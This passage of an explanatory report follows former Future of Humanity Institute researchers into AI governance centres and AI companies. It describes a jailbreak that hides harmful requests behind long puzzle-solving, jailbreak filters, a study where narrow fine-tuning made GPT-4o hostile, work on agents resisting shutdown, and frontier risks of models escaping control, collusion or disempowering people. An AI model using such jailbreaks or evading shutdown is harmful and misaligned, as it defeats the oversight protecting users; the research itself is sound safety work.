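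Some of AIGI's research is more technical than GovAI's. One group tested "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Companies had hoped that extra reasoning would make the models better at refusing harmful requests. The researchers hid harmful requests behind long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving and got past the safeguards in at least 94% of attempts on each of four models from 2025. The doctoral student Ben Harack led a separate report on how countries could check each other's compliance with an international agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe had found a similar problem in the history of nuclear weapons, where support for international control proved fragile.

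AIGI also brings governments and companies together. In July 2025 it held a workshop in Shanghai with Tsinghua University and other partners, where British, American and Chinese experts discussed how to spot and contain an international emergency caused by AI. GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 to be nearer to policymakers. That November, Britain's minister for AI and Leung of AISI spoke at an event in its new office. Henry de Zoete, once the prime minister's adviser on AI and now a senior adviser at AIGI, was on the panel. Centres like these seem able to gain access to governments whether or not they are part of a university.

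### Is AIGI a continuation of FHI?

Ord's work is the best reason to think so. He wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk that Sandberg treats as the culmination of FHI's work on the subject. At AIGI he has written a series of essays on how AI improves when developers use more computing power. He argues that the gains from training larger models on more data have slowed, and that companies have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Progress from reinforcement learning, he argues, may soon level off too. One of his papers is about what it would mean for regulation if companies put more computing power into running a model and less into training it. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training could then miss some powerful systems. GovAI lists the paper among its own publications.

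Janvi Ahuja, who models the spread of infectious diseases, is the other clear link between FHI and AIGI. She joined AIGI as an affiliate in 2025. AIGI's newsletter describes her as a doctoral candidate at Oxford's Big Data Institute and at FHI, which had closed a year and a half earlier. She was therefore connected to FHI as a student, and as an affiliate she may not be on AIGI's payroll.

Ord and Ahuja are two of the 28 staff members, students, advisers and affiliates named in that newsletter. The newsletter isn't a full staff list, and some of the others named may have had looser ties to FHI. Still, it gives little sign that FHI's researchers moved to AIGI as a group, as some of them had moved to GovAI.

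| | FHI | GovAI | AIGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Independent nonprofit in London, with a Washington programme | Oxford Martin School |
| Head | Nick Bostrom | Ben Garfinkel, a former FHI research fellow | Robert Trager, from GovAI |
| Main subjects | Existential risk, AI, biosecurity, macrostrategy, ethics | AI policy, risks from AI, its economic effects | AI policy, technical safety, law, finance |
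| Training | Two-year scholars and doctoral students | Three-month fellows and one-year scholars | Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers |

AIGI's subjects overlap with only one part of FHI's. Its newsletter covers AI agents, financial stability, technical standards and the law, but nothing like FHI's research on population ethics, extraterrestrial intelligence or copying a human brain into software. GovAI's subjects are just as narrow. In 2025 its researchers compared the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and estimated how many tasks in American companies AI could affect. FHI would probably have considered both topics too close to the present. The AI governance team left Oxford with its research agenda, but neither centre covers the broader mixture of subjects that surrounded this work at FHI.

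The Oxford Martin School, FHI's main funder in its early years, now hosts AIGI. This connects AIGI to FHI within the university, but it does not show that the school funds AIGI, and AIGI does not name its funders in the newsletter. GovAI is openly funded by FHI's largest funder, is led by a former FHI research fellow, and runs a scholars' scheme much like FHI's. It therefore has the better claim to be FHI's successor in AI governance, even though it has left the university.

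## Policy researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

GovAI and AIGI can advise AI companies but have no say in their decisions. Some of FHI's governance researchers took jobs at the companies instead. In 2018, Miles Brundage left for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Allan Dafoe and Toby Shevlane later went to Google DeepMind. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer with a looser tie to FHI, joined OpenAI in about 2019. Of the four, only Dafoe is still at the company he joined.

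| Person | Tie to FHI | Company | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Research fellow, 2016–2018 | OpenAI, 2018–2024 | Executive director of AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI companies (April 2026) |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Research affiliate of GovAI while it was part of FHI | OpenAI, about 2019–2024 | Managing director of research at the Institute for Law & AI (autumn 2026) |
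| Allan Dafoe | Founded and led the AI governance programme | Google DeepMind, since 2021 | Senior director of frontier strategy and governance (autumn 2026) |
| Toby Shevlane | One of the five FHI people in GovAI's 2021 announcement | Google DeepMind, by 2023 | Chief executive of Mantic, a forecasting company (autumn 2026) |

### The malicious-use report

Researchers at FHI and the AI companies worked together before any of the four changed jobs. In February 2017 Brundage and Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on the misuse of AI. Of the 36 listed participants, seven worked for AI developers: Dario Amodei and Jack Clark at OpenAI, three people at DeepMind, and one each at Google and Microsoft. One of the three from DeepMind was Jan Leike, who gave FHI as a second affiliation and years later resigned from OpenAI.

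On the first day, speakers introduced cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups then worked through possible attacks and defences. On the second, some participants voted on which countermeasures looked useful and practical. Brundage and Avin wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the finished report a year later as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

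*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* has 26 authors. Seven listed FHI as an employer, including Brundage, Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel, and four came from the Cambridge centre. Three were at OpenAI: Clark, Amodei and Michael Page. Page had attended the workshop as an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and changed jobs before the report came out. None of the 26 listed DeepMind as an employer. Clark is named third, and the names are in order of contribution, so at least one OpenAI employee did a good deal of the work.

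The report looked about five years ahead. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out. It also predicted that AI would make new kinds of attack possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. One of its examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to each victim. The criminal has to research the victims first, which limits how many he can target. AI could do the research and write the emails for many victims at once.

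Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow good practice from areas where people have more experience of such problems, such as computer security. It should also bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

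None of this would have required much of OpenAI. The harder proposals appear as questions for further research, such as whether AI researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, and whether a developer could keep a system on its own machines and let customers use it without seeing the technical details. The authors also worried that companies might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real concern was competition, and wanted anyone who withheld research to explain why publicly.

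### Brundage at OpenAI

Brundage joined OpenAI later in 2018 as a research scientist on its policy team. He then became head of policy research and finally senior adviser for "AGI readiness". In that role he advised OpenAI's executives and board on how well prepared they were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make a model misbehave. He also says they drove the company's first several system cards, documents that describe a model's risks and safeguards. The malicious-use report had urged AI developers to use red teaming extensively, so OpenAI seems to have adopted an idea from the Oxford workshop. But computer security specialists already used red teaming,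 and OpenAI might have copied them without Brundage.

The post is Brundage's own account of his work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who commented on drafts, so it may be more tactful than Brundage would have been in private. His claim about who started the red teaming is fairly believable, because his colleagues would have noticed if he had inflated it.

He left in October 2024, partly because OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and considered some limits reasonable, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Another reason was that he had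 told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. In the same post he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree.

According to Fortune (2024), Altman had earlier attacked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. Toner, like Brundage, had co-written the malicious-use report. Unlike him, she was supposed to supervise the chief executive, but both cases suggest that OpenAI cared a great deal about what its own people published.

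OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, the rest joined other teams, and some projects went to a new group called Mission Alignment. Obsolete's *End of an Era* says the team was disbanded and calls Brundage one of the last of OpenAI's old guard in safety and governance. Brundage describes the same changes more neutrally. Much of the research may well have continued, but OpenAI no longer had a team whose main job was to ask whether the company was ready for AGI. Another member of the team resigned later that year, partly because it was dissolved.

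### Auditing from outside

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025. He announced it on 15 January 2026, telling Fortune (2026) that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework. AVERI is an American nonprofit that wants every developer of the most advanced AI to undergo outside audits. Besides running it, Brundage advises RAND and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, according to *Miles Brundage*, his profile at IFP, a Washington think tank.

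*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such an audit would involve. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with the relevant standards. They would need secure access to the company's private information. Noemi Dreksler, the second author, works at GovAI, so Brundage is again writing with people from the organisation that grew out of his old team at FHI.

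AVERI prefers auditing a whole AI company to auditing one model at a time. Brundage discussed the idea with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein on an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). This approach makes particular sense given Acharya and Delaney's concern about the months when companies use models internally before release, because an auditor who saw only the released model would miss that period.

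A system card is the company's own account of its model, and an audit would check whether such accounts are true. Brundage's new project therefore addresses a weakness in a practice he helped establish. System cards are still useful to auditors because they provide more public claims to check.

AVERI can't force companies to share their internal records. The Decoder reports that, without a legal requirement, the institute hopes for pressure from business customers and insurers. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of AI companies who wanted more accountability. When Brundage left OpenAI, he expected to lose access to some information about the newest systems, but thought that enough was public to make his case. That may be true for policy research, but it is less true for auditing, which depends on what companies keep private.

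### O'Keefe and the windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies make a binding commitment in advance to give away part of any "windfall", meaning profits so large that a company could earn them only through an AI breakthrough that transformed the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for example by retraining people who had lost their jobs to machines. All six authors gave FHI's GovAI as their affiliation, but O'Keefe already had an OpenAI email address. Another author, Jade Leung, also worked at OpenAI before she joined the British government.

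The promise would work like income tax, with higher rates on higher bands of profit. The bands would depend on the size of the world economy, so inflation and ordinary growth wouldn't push a company into a higher one.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

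In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, but it owes 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

A company that signed in 2019 would have seen this as a remote possibility. The paper assumes that the company has a 1% chance of reaching such profits and would then pay the same sum every year for ever. It discounts future payments at 10% a year and puts the expected cost at $649 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. This figure looks too low. It matches a calculation that multiplies by 0.9 for each year, but the usual method divides by 1.1. That gives about $1.1 billion, or 2.6 times the donation, which would still be cheap for a large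 technology company.

The legal argument for the clause also rested on its low expected cost. American courts give managers wide latitude over donations and judge a decision by what the managers could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options, which may be worth little when a company grants them and billions a few years later.

"The Windfall Clause" addresses two objections. The first is that governments should simply tax the windfall. The paper accepts that taxation might be better, but argues that a clause needs only a company's consent, not a political majority, and could send money across borders. The second objection is that companies would find ways around the promise. The paper concedes more to this one, because careful drafting could close some loopholes but probably couldn't stop a company determined to break its word.

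No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI once capped the returns its investors and employees could earn, which is a similar idea, but there is no evidence that it got the idea from the paper. So having one of the paper's authors on staff was not enough to get OpenAI to adopt the proposal, even when the promise would have cost the company little.

O'Keefe was never closely tied to FHI. When the Future of Life Institute interviewed him about the paper, it introduced him as a research scientist at OpenAI and an affiliate of GovAI, which makes him much like one of FHI's research associates. He spent four and a half years at OpenAI in policy and legal roles, according to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe*. Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe* dates his departure to April 2024, based on his LinkedIn profile.

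During those years he kept working with GovAI. Its page on him lists *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper led by Markus Anderljung, among his publications, so a member of OpenAI's staff helped make the case for binding safety standards. He is now at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, where he also leads the Legal Frontiers team. LawAI's page on him lists several works from May 2026, including one on "advice and consent" for major government uses of AI and the proceedings of a workshop on "law-following AI", meaning AI systems designed to obey the law. He now works mainly on rules that would apply whether or not anyone had agreed to them, unlike the windfall clause, which depended on persuading companies to make a promise.

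### Dafoe, Shevlane and Google's safety framework

Before he turned to AI, Dafoe was a Yale professor who studied how great powers stay at peace. At DeepMind he first led a team for long-term strategy and governance, according to his profile at CSER, the Cambridge centre (*Allan Dafoe*). By July 2024 he was director of frontier safety and governance ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models). He wrote in a biography that month that he oversaw risk assessment, plans for reducing risk and tests for dangerous capabilities.

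Dafoe's current title, according to GovAI, is senior director of frontier strategy and governance. It no longer includes the word "safety", though that doesn't prove his duties have changed. Google DeepMind's frontier safety and governance teams report to a vice president, Tom Lue, who also oversees the company's lawyers and public policy staff, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. If Dafoe's team is among them, it reports to the same vice president as the people who defend Google's legal and political interests.

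Shevlane worked on the research behind such tests. In 2023 he was the lead author of *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, with Dafoe and Garfinkel among his co-authors. The paper separates two questions developers should ask about a model: whether it could cause extreme harm, and whether it is inclined to. Shevlane has since left to co-found Mantic.

Google DeepMind turned part of this thinking into company policy in its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra precautions. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version on 17 May 2024. The announcement and Dafoe's biography from two months later are the best evidence that an FHI alumnus helped to shape the policy. Three more versions followed, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Dafoe was in charge of the relevant work soon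 after the first version came out, but it is unclear how much his team contributed to the later ones.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, works in roughly these steps:

1. The company works out how a model could cause severe harm, and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum abilities the model would need. The risks it covers are weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that could speed up AI research itself or escape human control.
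2. It tests the model with "early warning evaluations". These have alert thresholds meant to go off before the model reaches a critical level.
3. If a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. This usually means protecting the model from theft and limiting what users can do with it.
4. The company assesses the risk that remains. If the model has reached a critical level, staff also prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that it is safe enough to use.
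5. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. They cover risks from weapons, AI research and loss of control.

The last step gives the company a lot of discretion. When Google DeepMind decides if it can release a model that could be misused, it may consider whether similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. Sophie Williams and her colleagues at GovAI, Dafoe's old organisation, criticised this kind of allowance in 2025.

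For misuse risks, the framework requires limits on what users can do with a model only if the model is released outside the company. It allows for outside experts "where required or appropriate", so the company decides when to involve them unless the law requires it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement, mainly because of its lower thresholds and stricter security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement.

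Google DeepMind would probably have adopted a similar safety policy without Dafoe. Two other leading AI companies had already done so, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI systems, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver. Dafoe may have led Google to adopt its policy sooner or made the policy better, but that is harder to check.

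### What insiders can restrain

When Brundage left OpenAI, he still argued for working inside AI companies. Advanced AI is subject to very little regulation so far, he said, so company employees make most of the decisions about it, and the care they take matters. He thought most people who could work at OpenAI should, especially on safety and security, but that policy research was more often better done from outside. The opposing view is that respected researchers at AI companies reassure governments and the public while executives make the important decisions without them.

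Google's handling of its Gemini 4 Argon model is a fair test of Brundage's view. On 30 September 2026, the company said it would withhold Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the framework's critical and tracked capability levels, and covers independent external testing and a "trusted access" programme.

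Holding back a leading product costs money, so Google seems to take at least some of its safety procedures seriously. The decision resembles the controlled access that the malicious-use report discussed in 2018. But it doesn't show that the framework compelled Google to hold the product back, or that Dafoe's team argued for the restriction. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could have led the company to the same choice.

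A dispute over military work supports the more pessimistic view. Alex Turner resigned from Google after failing to stop it from giving the US Department of War (formerly Defense) very broad rights to use its models. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that these rights extend to autonomous weapons, and that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sold the company to Google on the condition that nothing like this would happen. This is mostly Turner's side of the story, as retold by a critic of the deal. If it is accurate, neither Turner's objections nor Hassabis's condition of sale stopped Google.

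The Frontier Safety Framework probably did not affect that contract, because it defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", and Google is very unlikely to count its own government as one. An insider can help write a strict policy on bioweapons without having any influence over whom the company sells to.

OpenAI's decision to break up the AGI Readiness team also counts against the optimistic view, though less clearly. Brundage had told the company's leaders what he thought they were missing, but as an adviser he couldn't make them act on it. But he left by choice and didn't report that they had rejected any specific warning.

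It is harder to say whether people like Brundage and Dafoe make their employers look safer than they are. Showing that they do would require a case where a regulator or customer asked fewer questions because of them, and none of these decisions is one.

Dafoe has argued that people who want to change the course of history should put their effort where its effects will last, and avoid fights in which military or economic competition will cancel out their efforts. By that standard, the framework was a sensible project for him, while the military contract looks like the kind of fight he would have expected to lose.

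## Alignment researchers and the move to Anthropic

Jan Leike co-leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to his mentor profile (*Jan Leike*) at MATS, a research training programme. He is probably the best-known technical researcher to have worked at FHI and the strongest example of a path from the institute to Anthropic. The profile traces his career back through OpenAI and DeepMind to his doctorate in Australia, but it does not mention FHI.

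### Six months in Oxford

FHI hired Leike as its machine learning research fellow in 2016, at the same time as Brundage. Wikipedia's *Jan Leike* describes the job as a six-month postdoctoral fellowship, which fits the other dates. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists him as having already moved to DeepMind while remaining an FHI research associate. The review describes a January 2017 announcement as past and a February 2017 workshop as upcoming, so he had left by about the start of that year. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, reports that he spent four years at DeepMind before early 2021, which also puts the move at roughly the start of 2017.

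He remained an associate for more than a year. The March 2018 podcast episode *How to actually become an AI alignment researcher* still introduces him as one, and a photograph in Sandberg's report shows him at an AI safety discussion at FHI that January. He therefore counts as an alumnus, but only on the basis of about half a year.

Safety researchers from FHI and DeepMind already met every week and held monthly seminars, alternating between Oxford and London. But Leike didn't need FHI to meet people at DeepMind. He won a best student paper award in 2016 for work with his doctoral supervisor and Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher. Even without FHI, he might well have gone to DeepMind straight from his doctorate.

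His work at FHI was on reinforcement learning, especially the numerical rewards that a system is trained to earn. FHI announced that he was working with OpenAI and DeepMind on what such a system might do when rewards become rare, or stop because nobody is overseeing it. He also wrote a paper with FHI's Owain Evans and two others in which the system incurred a penalty each time it checked its reward. Human supervision raises much the same problem, because people's judgements are useful but expensive.

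### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Leike and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It deals with goals that are hard to write down as a formula. Nobody has a good formula for a graceful backflip or a helpful answer, but most people can look at two attempts and say which is better. The method uses these comparisons:

1. The system produces two outputs for the same task. In 2017 these were short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game. For a chatbot they are two answers to one question.
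2. A person picks the better one.
3. The developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to many such choices. It gives each output a score, *r*.
4. The system trains by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model, which can judge millions of outputs without a person.
5. People compare some of the new outputs, and the developers update the reward model.

In the third step, the scores have to predict what people will choose. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

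P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The formula gives 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's actual choices as closely as possible. The fourth step can go wrong because a system that trains for long enough may find strange outputs that score well but that no person would like. Chatbot developers therefore usually penalise the system for moving too far from the model they started with.

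A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Ough says that Leike helped create the method after a period at FHI, and the dates support this. Leike worked on missing rewards during his months in Oxford. The 2017 paper, on which he was second author, came out when he was at DeepMind, and his work with language models came later. The first author, Paul Christiano, was also an FHI research associate and had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2016. Both men had loose ties to FHI, but neither was on its staff when the paper appeared. Other researchers had trained robots on human preferences some years earlier, and the 2017 paper made the idea work with large neural networks and far less human effort. FHI can reasonably claim to have employed Leike while he was thinking about a related problem, but not to have produced the method.

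Leike's co-authors on the paper included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021. His work with them, years before the company existed, explains his later move there at least as well as his time at FHI does.

A serious weakness of the method is that people often can't tell which output is better when the outputs are long computer programs or scientific arguments. At DeepMind, Leike proposed to solve this with recursive reward modelling, in which people judge hard tasks with the help of AI assistants trained by the same method on easier tasks. For example, one assistant might look for bugs in a program, and another might check whether it does what the user asked. The assistants' mistakes could add up, however. David Krueger, a former FHI intern, co-authored the proposal. By December 2019 Leike led DeepMind's agent alignment team, one of three teams in its technical group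 for artificial general intelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 and worked on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it on human preferences, and in tests people preferred the answers of a small version to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. Leike had developed the technique for safety, but it also made products much better. Some safety researchers regret this because it probably sped up the commercial race. Others reply that companies will widely adopt a safety method only if it also makes their products more useful.

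In mid-2023 OpenAI put Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in charge of a new Superalignment team. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then have many copies of it work on controlling much more capable systems. The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured.

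Leike resigned in May 2024 and gave his reasons on X two days later. He had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and thought it should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. His team had struggled to get computing power. He wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In reply, Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

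This is Leike's side of a dispute, and he published no figures for the computing power his team received. But Altman did not contradict him, and Leike gave up a senior position to make the complaint. It was also more specific than Brundage's, which was mainly about the freedom to publish. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month and said he would continue the same research there.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in January 2025, is an example of the work he has been involved in there. It deals with jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a model generate many examples of each, and used these to train two filters. One checks what the user asks and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic tried about 10,000 artificial jailbreaks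 on Claude, and 86% worked without the filters, compared with 4.4% with them. The filters raised Claude's refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by about 24%.

People had also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding one trick that worked on all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the following month someone found such a trick in a public test of a newer version. The filters make misuse harder, but they don't change how the model itself tends to behave, which is the problem Leike's Superalignment team had set out to solve.

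Leike is near the end of a list of about 40 authors, where senior researchers usually appear. The first author, Mrinank Sharma, also has a tie to FHI.

### Researchers who built their own groups

Several of FHI's other alignment researchers never joined a large AI company, including Owain Evans, who was at the institute for much longer than Leike. In 2016 he was running its internships in AI safety and machine learning. His interns, like Leike, studied how a system can learn under limited human oversight. In a 2017 paper, a person blocked a system's dangerous moves in simple video games until a program had learned to block them instead. One of the 2016 interns, Daniel Filan, later interviewed Leike about Superalignment.

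Evans is best known for TruthfulQA, a test he published in 2021 with Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition, and many invite a popular mistake. A model that has learned to imitate what people write may say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The best model in 2021 answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Ough says Evans made the test with two FHI research scholars, but Hilton worked at OpenAI. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest, partly because its questions have been public for years and newer models may have seen the answers in training.

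Evans now leads Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In February 2025 his group published *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave much more widely. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for computer code and the reply contained a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that called for humans to be enslaved. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to those questions.

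The comparison groups are the most convincing part of the experiment. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class, so the bad code alone can't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant deceiving its user. The 20% figure overstates how often the effect appears, because the researchers had picked the eight questions to show it clearly. On a broader set they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Even so, a developer who adapts a model for one narrow job can't safely assume the rest of its behaviour will stay the same.

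The experiment required access to a commercial model, but not a job at the company that made it. Leaving FHI for a small independent group seems to have hindered Evans little, at least in this kind of research.

Stuart Armstrong started a company. FHI had hired him in 2011 to work on technical AI safety. He wrote his best-known FHI paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, with Orseau of DeepMind. A robot that people often switch off when it goes outside may learn to stay inside, or to avoid being switched off. Orseau and Armstrong showed how certain learning systems could ignore interruptions when working out which actions bring reward, so that they would have no reason to resist being interrupted. In the same period, other FHI researchers studied how to keep an AI system isolated and how to have it infer people's values from their behaviour.

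Armstrong later co-founded Aligned AI in Oxford with Rebecca Gorman and became its chief mathematician. The company works on the problem of AI systems learning the wrong goal in training. For example, if the prize in a game is always at the right-hand end during training, a program may learn to run right instead of to collect the prize, and nobody can tell which it has learned until the prize is moved. Aligned AI hopes to publish a solution and sell it. It has published too few results to show whether it can do either at the scale of the largest models.

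Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's COVID-19 forecasting, was at the institute from 2018 to 2023, so he stayed through most of the hiring freeze. He leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Krueger and four others argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

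- Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
- AI could replace people in more and more of these roles, each time because it is cheaper or better.
- Institutions would then have less reason to respond to what people want, and people would have less power to make them.
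- The changes would reinforce each other. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to regulate them on behalf of voters.

The main objection is that people could still own the AI systems and direct them to act in their interests. If the systems were loyal, they could also warn their owners about the trend and help reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each owner would have to compete with others who handed more control to AI. This question is as much about politics and economics as computer science, and it is closer to the broad questions FHI liked than most alignment research at AI companies is.

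Lewis Hammond joined FHI in 2019 and was still there when it closed. He then became research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which he wrote with many co-authors, sorts the dangers into three kinds. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may end up in conflict, and systems that people want to compete may collude, as two pricing programs might do at customers' expense. Testing one model at a time can miss all of these. Allan Dafoe and Amodei of Anthropic also have ties to the foundation, according to *AI Watch*, Issa Rice's database of people in AI safety.

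### Doctoral students

FHI's doctoral students are harder to trace than its staff, because *AI Watch* lists them under the institute but doesn't record whether FHI paid for their studies. Sharma, one of these students, studied at Oxford. He and Kulveit helped write a study of government measures against COVID-19 that Sandberg counts among FHI's contributions. Sharma had joined Anthropic by 2023, later led its safeguards research, and resigned in February 2026.

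Two others on the FHI list, Clare Lyle and Sebastian Farquhar, also took doctorates at Oxford and have since published research from Google DeepMind. Lyle studies why neural networks can lose the ability to learn. Farquhar, who wrote at FHI in 2016 about the risks of dangerous virus experiments, works on AI safety. Oxford's computer science and engineering departments send graduates to DeepMind every year, so both could easily have gone there without FHI.

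### What an internship proves

Leopold Aschenbrenner appears to be an even better example than Leike of a path from FHI to the AI companies. He was an intern at the institute and later joined Leike's Superalignment team at OpenAI. The company dismissed him in April 2024, on grounds he disputes. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays in which he predicted AI as capable as human researchers by about 2027, and then started an investment fund.

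But the tie to FHI explains very little of this. His paper on economic growth and existential risk came out as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, so it could be credited at least as much to that institute as to FHI. Between Oxford and OpenAI he worked for a philanthropic fund. He and Leike were colleagues at OpenAI, but Leike had left FHI's staff years before Aschenbrenner was an intern there. FHI had employed Leike for six months and hosted Aschenbrenner as a student, so listing both as former FHI people on the Superalignment team would suggest a closer connection than they had.

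### How many went to Anthropic

*AI Watch* makes a rough comparison possible. In June 2024 it listed 71 people under FHI, including associates and interns.

| Company | People listed | Also listed under FHI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 363 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 91 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 170 | 0 |

These figures are too low. The database does not record Leike's moves to OpenAI and Anthropic, Dafoe's job at DeepMind or Sharma's at Anthropic. It also counts people with slight connections. One of the two at DeepMind is Bostrom, and one of the five at OpenAI is Helen Toner, who was on its board. The table is still a useful check on the idea that many FHI people went to Anthropic, because a large group would probably appear in it at least partly.

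Two names on Rice's Anthropic list, Tanya Singh and Devi Borg, match those of people from FHI, but they may not be the same people, especially since Singh is a common name. FHI's Tanya Singh was the operations manager, who left in June 2022. Its Devi Borg worked with Sandberg in 2016 on whether brain-computer interfaces could make AI safer, but as a visiting researcher she would not count as an alumnus anyway.

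Leike is therefore the only FHI alumnus, in the strict sense, whose current job at Anthropic is confirmed. Sharma would be a second to have worked there if FHI funded his doctorate, and Singh would be a third if the name is hers. The true number may be higher, since public lists are most likely to omit operations staff and former students.

Three people would be too few to show a regular path from FHI to Anthropic, especially as the two confirmed cases took different routes. Leike joined Anthropic more than seven years after he left FHI's staff, having worked at two other companies in between, and Sharma came from a doctorate at Oxford. Direct moves were also unlikely because Anthropic was founded in 2021, after FHI's hiring freeze had begun, so the technical researchers who left FHI in its best years could not have gone straight there.

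## The British government and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

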